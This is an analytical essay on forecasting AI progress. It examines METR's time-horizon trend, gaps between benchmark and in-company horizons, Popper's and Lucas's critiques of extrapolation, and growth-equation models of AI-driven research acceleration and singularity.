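The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a model succeeds on a task that takes people time t. A is the model's ability, and β and f are the same for all models. A more complex version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, on all twelve scores the two statisticians used.

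The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is easy. The flat stretch mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest recent models, the straight and flexible curves are almost the same.

When Fithian and Nguyen plotted the abilities themselves, rescaled to match METR's axis, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. So METR's straight line may have been measuring ability all along, with hours as an approximate label.

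Ability in this sense does have equal steps. If β is about 1 in METR's formula, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task. A model that succeeds on a task half the time would succeed two times in three after one doubling and four times in five after two. This gives "steady progress" an exact meaning, but only for METR's tasks. Lewis considers such a scale a sound way to measure, but says it measures the wrong thing.

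The bigger worry for forecasts is that f may not stay straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. If f were flat between a week and a month, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon from one to the other. If f were steep there, the horizon would nearly stop growing even though AI kept improving at the same rate. The doubling time would change in both cases, but the change would not show that AI progress had sped up or slowed down.

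The time humans take also predicts difficulty less well on other sets of tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that human time had a correlation of only about 0.42 with difficulty across 1,676 tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to maths and programming puzzles. It concluded that the resulting horizons summarise performance on a specific benchmark, and that the logistic curve is convenient but doesn't explain how models fail.

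### From METR's tasks to other work

In its January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR explains that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, since an AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. It adds that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily take over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

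Time horizons vary widely by domain. They are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee is about two minutes.

A forecaster who treats such a gap as a delay assumes that both fields improve at the same rate. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If visual computer use improved as fast as software, doubling every 3.6 months, it would be 19 to 24 months behind. METR's chart of software tasks can't show whether the rates match.

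Nobody has yet defined what very long horizons mean, so it is unclear what AI would be able to do at the projected date for a three-year horizon. It might be able to stand in for an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR says there is "no right answer", because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

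In November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

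These results are good evidence that a long horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean equal skill at everything else. They show little about the rate of progress, because two models that both score zero for producing no useful designs might still differ greatly in ability. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may partly be that progress on such tasks comes later.

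### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on real work, which lets us test the interpretation more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks that its researchers delegate to them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

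Some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate rather than from better models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in the agents. If researchers instead gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, the success rate could understate the agents' improvement.

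Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons and compared them with internal horizons, using OpenAI's figures and some that Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model. These benchmark-based horizons were 33 times the internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He calculated that the AI 2027 scenario's horizons were further off, by factors of 111 and 114. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

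We can check this roughly by fitting METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's four percentages, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fitted 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It barely grew between March and October, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data, since it lies far below the shortest tasks measured. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, while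 the 50% horizon would have risen by only 11 minutes.

One of the objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. This doesn't vindicate the benchmark figures, because a similar gap appears without the ECI. In November, METR measured 27 hours for public models, which is 12 times the fitted 50% horizon at OpenAI. At 80% success, the ratio is about 25 if METR's curve is still about as steep as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

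Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, because that gap compares the best models from any company with OpenAI's own work. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, for which Naam matched the estimates to the models in use. Anthropic's own data don't show how large its lead is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but this counts work under human supervision and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

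The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible as described, so a person would fail at them too. If 15% of the tasks were like that, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for this would double the fitted 80% horizon, to about 33 minutes. The gap would be halved but still large. OpenAI would have to measure how often its researchers complete the same tasks to settle the matter.

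Much of the remaining gap may exist because the two sets of hours refer to different kinds of workers. METR times outside professionals who have never seen the code, while OpenAI's estimates probably refer to people who know its systems well. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on METR's code, and a difference of that size would account for most of the twelvefold gap at 50% success. So Naam's title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, seems too strong for METR's chart, since METR never claimed to use a lab researcher's hours. But he is right to object when forecasters treat 27 hours on the chart as more than three days of such a researcher's work.

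The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant factor of 12 is about 3.6 doublings, which would delay every date by 13 months at METR's current pace. A widening gap would delay later dates by more. The doubling time is five months at OpenAI and 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which suggests some widening, but a change in what researchers delegate could easily produce a difference that small.

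### What follows if only the ordering is reliable

If Lewis is right that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, we can still say whether and when one model overtook another. We can also measure lags, because calendar time has equal steps even if capability doesn't. If an open model reaches in November the score that a closed model reached in May, it is six months behind, however we space the scores. The date on which models first beat skilled people at a set of tasks doesn't depend on that spacing either.

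Without a meaningful scale, claims about the speed of progress would have no support. Ranks can't replace the scale, because they depend on how often companies release models. If a company releases one greatly improved model after six months, the top of the ranking moves up one place, but it moves up a hundred places if the company releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model.

As Lewis accepts, people can often go slightly beyond ranking things and compare the gaps between them. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, we can be confident that the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But such judgments are much too coarse to give a doubling time.

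A forecaster also can't use an ordering to predict when a model will reach a threshold that none has reached, because any rising curve would fit the same ordering. Predicting a date requires a quantity with its own units, such as hours, dollars or a success rate. The forecast of a 167-hour horizon meets that condition, as long as it covers only tasks like METR's.

Lewis would rather people argued about specific indicators, such as unemployment or, for cyber risk, security incidents and insurance premiums, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress. Economic measures matter to people directly, but they tend to lag, and the time horizon predicts them poorly. For example, nobody could have worked out from the horizons the results of METR's studies of software engineers, which found that AI slowed them down by about 20% when horizons were about one hour and, with many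 caveats, sped them up by about 20% when horizons were about five hours.

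## Is a trend a law, and what makes one break?

A trend is not a law, because it describes one period of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, while a law holds wherever its conditions are met. The philosopher Karl Popper drew this distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he argued against the idea that history follows laws we can use to predict its course. The steady doubling of AI's time horizon is a trend in Popper's sense, so how far ahead we can project it depends on what keeps it going.

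### Conditions that are easy to forget

Popper explains the distinction with a piece of thread, in passages that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints. He supposes a law that any thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound, and an "initial condition" that someone hangs two pounds from such a thread. Together they explain why the thread breaks.

Trends depend on initial conditions too, but people often forget those conditions. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories. Popper answered that we should hardly expect this trend to continue in a population that is shrinking fast. Someone who forgets the conditions believes in what Popper called an "absolute trend" and can't imagine what would make it disappear.

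The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's view that astronomers predict the date of an eclipse by combining a conditional prediction ("if the bodies move like this, an eclipse will follow") with the fact that the condition holds. This method works far ahead only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. The AI industry has none of these properties, so the method can't predict its distant future.

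Popper thought trends had some use and accepted that some of them have explanations. "Models will have a one-month horizon in mid-2029" is a respectable forecast if we add "if computing power, spending and research methods keep improving as they have". The criticism therefore applies more to people who repeat the date without the conditions than to Kwa and colleagues, who discussed several of them.

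### Can we predict discoveries?

*Can we predict the future course of history?* presents Popper's second argument, from the book's preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history. Popper held that the argument excludes prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

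AI research consists largely of producing new knowledge, so the argument should apply to it if it applies to anything. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has developed the argument further. He told the podcaster Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 could have included nuclear power. Even someone who had somehow learned that it was coming might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. They would have been wrong because an environmental movement later turned people against nuclear power, which nobody in 1900 knew would happen.

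Deutsch accepts predictions that follow from a good explanation, such as the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and calls the rest prophecy. In a passage Zender quotes, Deutsch adds that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. Some of Deutsch's readers have applied this argument to the AI 2027 scenario, saying that it is prophecy and that statistics cannot make it a prediction.

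Deutsch also claimed, in a talk summarised in Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, that progress in AI is not progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as a person. If he is right, a longer time horizon would not bring AGI any closer. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he has accepted that it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if a model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

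The argument about knowledge has a gap, though. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the argument's main premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there is any such knowledge to come. Similarly, a professor can tell students that they can't answer questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any. The essay also mentions a simpler reply, that people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

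In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls a seminar in September 2025 at which someone asked whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Häggström bet on AI with no idea how the proof would go, and AI found it in November 2026. One correct bet between two options is little evidence of forecasting skill, but it does show that predicting a discovery doesn't require making it first.

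AI forecasters usually need to know how fast discoveries add up, but not what they are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

Progress is steadier when it comes from many small improvements than when it comes from a few large ones. If improvements of 1.1% arrive independently, at an average of 100 a year, efficiency triples in an average year. In about two years out of three, the gain is between 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold, even though nobody foresees any of the individual improvements. If progress instead comes from discoveries that each triple efficiency, and these arrive independently at an average of one a year, more than a third of years bring no gain and about a quarter bring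 a gain of ninefold or more.

So Deutsch's argument seems right about forecasts that depend on one missing idea, but too strong for forecasts of many small gains. Large breakthroughs are so rare that their rate is hard to estimate. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* counts perhaps two in the last 20 years or so that massively broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly training ever larger models to generate text. If such breakthroughs arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 39%. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 6% to 84%. An interval that wide leaves us not far from Deutsch's view that we have no probability at all.

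### What keeps the trend going

A steady growth rate also depends on certain conditions. Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates to get the growth of "effective compute", which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware.

| What grows | Rate per year | How long it has lasted or may last |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | Six decades so far |
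| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | A decade so far; trillions of dollars needed after 2030, according to *METR Time Horizons* |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times, perhaps 6 | About a decade so far |

The product is about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 times a year.

Spending looks likely to be the first of these to slow. If it kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spent $50 billion on hardware in 2026 would spend nearly $2 trillion in 2030. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years. Genewein and colleagues think the overall pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and point to investment in power plants and very large data centres. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. A shortage of good training data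 could also slow progress, though companies may get around it by training models on data the models generate.

If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, which is 62% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added the same number of doublings as before, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.8 months. This estimate is probably too optimistic. Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would likely slow too.

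The number of AI researchers is harder to project. Genewein and colleagues call the current number unprecedented, but training a researcher takes years, so the workforce cannot keep growing as fast as hardware spending has. Further growth in research effort would increasingly have to come from AI.

These estimates suggest that the conditions could hold until about 2029 or 2030, but there is much less evidence about later years. Whether a forecast falls inside that window depends on the slope. If horizons double every seven months from one hour in March 2025, models reach year-long tasks in 2031, after spending is likely to have slowed. Doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026 would move that date up to autumn 2028.

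### The change of slope around 2024

The trend appears to have broken once already. Horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every four months afterwards. Statisticians use the term "structural break" for a lasting change like this, after which a fit to the earlier data no longer describes the later data.

Over the two years from January 2024, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 doublings and doubling every four months gives 6, so the faster trend ends about six times as high. The gap is hard to see at first because the two lines separate by only about a tenth of a doubling each month. After nine months they differ by a factor of two, which is roughly the uncertainty in the horizon of a single recent model. METR's original estimate for 2024 rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

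A steeper slope is also hard to tell from a one-time jump. If horizons had suddenly grown sixfold and then gone back to doubling every seven months, they would have ended 2025 at the level they actually reached. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for later years. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 that April, followed by progress closer to the historical average. In early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar pattern in the horizons at 80% success, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly, and return to their earlier slope after o3.

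The usual explanation for the break is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies used RL to teach models to reason step by step before answering, and Epoch AI found that the acceleration in several measures seemed to correspond with the release of these reasoning models.

The arrival of reasoning models only loosely matches the timing of the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* dates the speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index to early 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until that September. Either the break came later than the fitted lines suggest, which is possible with so few points, or something else started it. One possibility is training models to act as agents, which Kwa and colleagues suspected as a cause.

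### Why reinforcement learning might give only a temporary boost

The explanation leads to a testable prediction. When companies began training models to reason, RL used only a small part of their computing power, so they could increase RL very quickly without spending much more overall. Once RL takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power.

Suppose RL starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows a hundredfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. RL's share then grows 25-fold a year and reaches the whole total in about 17 months, after which RL can grow no faster than the total. Starting from 0.1% would delay this by only nine months, but if RL grew tenfold a year instead, it would take five years. The date of the slowdown depends mostly on how fast companies have been expanding RL, a figure they rarely publish.

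*METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth, guessing that the rapid expansion could probably not last much more than another year. Horizons would then return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. According to the post, the same would follow if the gains had come mainly from letting models use more computing power on each answer, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued. The gains made in 2024 and 2025 would remain after such a slowdown. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

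The November 2026 figures from Kinniment and colleagues showed no such slowdown. A commenter on Greenblatt's post had made a more accurate forecast in 2025, arguing that doubling every four months already reflected the easy gains from RL. The commenter therefore expected the fast trend to continue without speeding up again.

Comparing the horizons measured for August 2025 and November 2026 could still suggest a slowdown, but the two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so they are poor evidence about the recent rate. Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's re-estimated horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives about 24 hours by November 2026, close to the 27 hours METR measured.

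RL may also have become less important without the trend slowing, because something else drove progress instead. In November 2026, METR assessed how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. The earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this speed-up came on top of whatever RL had already added.

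This gives a rough range for AI R&D acceleration, which is how many times faster progress is because AI helps with the research. If AI caused half of the speedup, progress without it would have been 1.5 times as fast as before, so the acceleration is 2/1.5, or about 1.3. If AI caused all of it, the acceleration is 2. Both figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025. Anthropic's redactions make the evidence behind these figures hard for outsiders to judge, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

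Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how much of the recent speed-up to attribute to AI's work and how much to progress having become easier, as it did with RL. The split matters for forecasts because gains from expanding RL should fade as it reaches its limit, while gains from AI's work could grow as AI improves. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but not the possibility that it will do so later. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. That is encouraging for anyone projecting the trend, but Popper's complaint was that people fail to imagine the conditions that would end a trend.

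If this account is right, larger models sustained the doubling at first, then RL did, and now AI's own research increasingly does. A straight line on METR's chart would then be weak evidence that any one cause will last. It would be somewhat better evidence that researchers tend to find a new source of progress before the old one runs out, but they have had to do so only a few times.

### When people respond to the forecast

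Conditions can also change because people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique. In the 1960s, records from several countries showed that unemployment was lower in years when inflation was higher, and some economists thought governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the relation had held while people expected fairly stable prices. As inflation rose, workers and firms came to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas concluded that we can't use a relation estimated under one policy to predict what will happen under another.

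Something similar happened to AI forecasts based on computing power. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power and time horizons had both grown about three- to fourfold a year. A forecaster could reasonably have projected that relation forward. Then companies changed how they trained their models, and horizons grew about tenfold a year while computing costs rose no faster than before. After two years, the projected horizon would have been about a tenth of the actual one.

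The critique also applies to the chart. According to the same post, METR's tasks measure coding, which AI companies focus on disproportionately. If companies start choosing training problems because they resemble METR's tasks, horizons will rise faster than models' usefulness elsewhere, and the old relation between the two will no longer hold.

A published forecast can itself change people's behaviour. Chipmakers planned for decades around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and their shared plans helped keep it true. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, a summary of Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*, warns that treating predictions as facts can make possible outcomes inevitable. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could help fulfil themselves by attracting money for the computing power that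 the progress requires. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently had a blockbuster share offering, though this doesn't show how many investors had such forecasts in mind. Evidence can also speed up AI progress more directly. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly less than a year away. Mowshowitz thought the result would probably be disastrous, and pointed out that society could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop.

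The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle allow for such reactions. Suppose a milestone would arrive in 60 months without a published forecast, but the public expects it in 100. Suppose also that investors bring it forward by one month for every five months by which a published forecast is earlier than 100. A forecast of 60 months will be wrong, because the milestone will arrive in 52, but a forecast of 50 months will come true. If people instead delay the milestone at the same rate, a forecast of about 67 months will come true.

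To find that number, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react and in which direction. METR's past measurements of AI can't show this, because METR made them before people had seen the forecast. The outcome also doesn't always show whether the forecaster was right. If a forecast leads governments to pause AI development, the milestone will not arrive on time, even if the forecaster was correct about what would have happened without the pause.

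## Do models of cause and effect avoid the objection?

Models of cause and effect avoid part of the objection. Some forecasters model what drives AI progress instead of extending its trend, and the most important driver in their models is AI that speeds up AI research. If better AI helps companies build the next AI sooner, progress should become faster than the past trend, and a model of this feedback can predict the change before it appears in the data. But the size of the change depends on a few numbers that forecasters estimate from past research, and a small error in one of them can change the forecast from steady growth to explosive growth.

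### The standard equation

Several recent models start from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory research drives growth, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ describes how progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. It is normally at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as much progress. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower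 growth, and steady growth needs more researchers every year.

AI could supply them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes the equation. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power provides. If AI does all the research, the workforce is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

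dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, which we can call k. Writing r for 1 + λ − β gives the standard equation for self-improving AI:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Doubling A now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows. (Many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

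*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. It starts from a recent estimate that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Without the acceleration, nine doublings would take more than 40 months.

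If the doublings kept shortening in this way, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. But Chan and colleagues say the equation breaks down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast.

### A difference of 0.1

To see how much depends on r, suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (r − 1) × t)^(−1/(r − 1))

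When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(r − 1) years, and A becomes infinite.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | infinite | no value |

After one year the highest curve is 18% above the lowest, a smaller gap than the error in a typical recent model's time horizon. By year ten, one curve has grown about a thousandfold, while another became infinite at year five. So forecasters can't learn r in time by watching the first year of the process, and have to estimate it from earlier research, which was done mostly by people.

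### How researchers estimate r

The values that Chan and colleagues used are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. The method compares how many times research output has doubled with how many times research input has. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, the ratio λ/β would be 1.5.

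Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields began at 0.73 and 0.38. With β close to 1, r is almost equal to the ratio. The narrowest of the three intervals, from 0.73 to 2.09, is therefore more than ten times as wide as the steps of 0.1 in the table.

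The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the data. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, but counting papers on language misses the ideas that language researchers borrowed from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. To measure the results of that research, they had only an average rate of software improvement, so they assumed the rate had been constant.

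That assumption affects the dates. If progress is constant, the data can determine only the ratio of λ to β, because doubling or halving both fits equally well, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If we halve both, to 0.70 and 0.505, and keep the 4.5-month start, the ratio is still 1.39, but progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. Halving also brings λ below its usual limit of 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which is possible if they learn a lot from each other, but may also be a sign that something else caused part of the progress.

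Chan and colleagues point out that computing power and software improved together throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates of λ/β too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which pushes them down.

Ho and Whitfill's second measure uses staff and computing power at OpenAI since late 2022. They estimated that computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for the rest, total input grew at 1.15 a year and λ/β is about 0.96. The estimates from the two measures therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

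### Whether experiments hold research back

The standard equation counts researchers and ignores the computing power they need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, doubling the researchers alone raises the input by only 26%, and λ/β has to be cut to a third of its value. Their central estimates of λ/β then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the equation no longer predicts an explosion.

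One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Whether this is enough depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful, which nobody has settled. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power would limit progress much less.

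A different kind of limit comes from a formula economists often use to combine two inputs, in which a parameter ρ sets how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, unlimited researchers working with fixed computing power can speed up progress by at most a fixed factor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts that factor at about 30 for ρ = −0.2. If the two inputs have equal weight, the exact limit is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2, about 1,000 for ρ = −0.1 and less than 6 for ρ = −0.4. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

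So the choice of equation can matter as much as r. With computing power fixed, the power law leads to infinity, while ρ = −0.4 leads to a speed-up that a company might achieve and that outsiders might take some time to notice.

### A singularity needs an ever-shorter loop

In a paper from August 2026, Ord examines which conclusions depend on the power law. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord replaces the growth rate k × A^r with a general function, f(A). A small increase dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). The model has a finite-time singularity only if that integral is finite.

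If f(A) = A log A, growth is superexponential because the growth rate rises with log A, but A remains finite at every date. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Ord suggests this form could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose slowly with the number of researchers, as they learned a little from one another. A forecaster who assumes a power law rules out this form before looking at any data.

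This exception is narrow, since raising A to even a slightly higher power brings the singularity back. Ord's second result applies much more widely. The standard equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to design, train and deploy an AI before that AI can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. With instantaneous feedback, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each trip around the loop takes one unit instead, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows very quickly, but every value is finite. The values stay finite for any function f as long as the generation time stays above some minimum.

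A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Times of 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition because they add up to 2 months. Times of 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each AI improves on the last. If the times shrink fast enough, even small improvements are enough for a singularity, provided that the improvements add up without limit.

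Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten the loop indefinitely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds but change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more, but companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

A shrinking doubling time need not lead to a singularity. Doubling times can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, because each generation may improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord gives the example of an AI whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite, though many people would take the rising growth rate as the start of a singularity.

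Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. The result therefore counts much more against predicting a date when growth becomes infinite than against predicting a dangerous acceleration.

### When improvements arrive at random

The standard equation also gives a single date for each set of parameters, which makes the forecast look more precise than it is. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A grows. They used Chan and colleagues' parameters and stressed that the results illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast real events.

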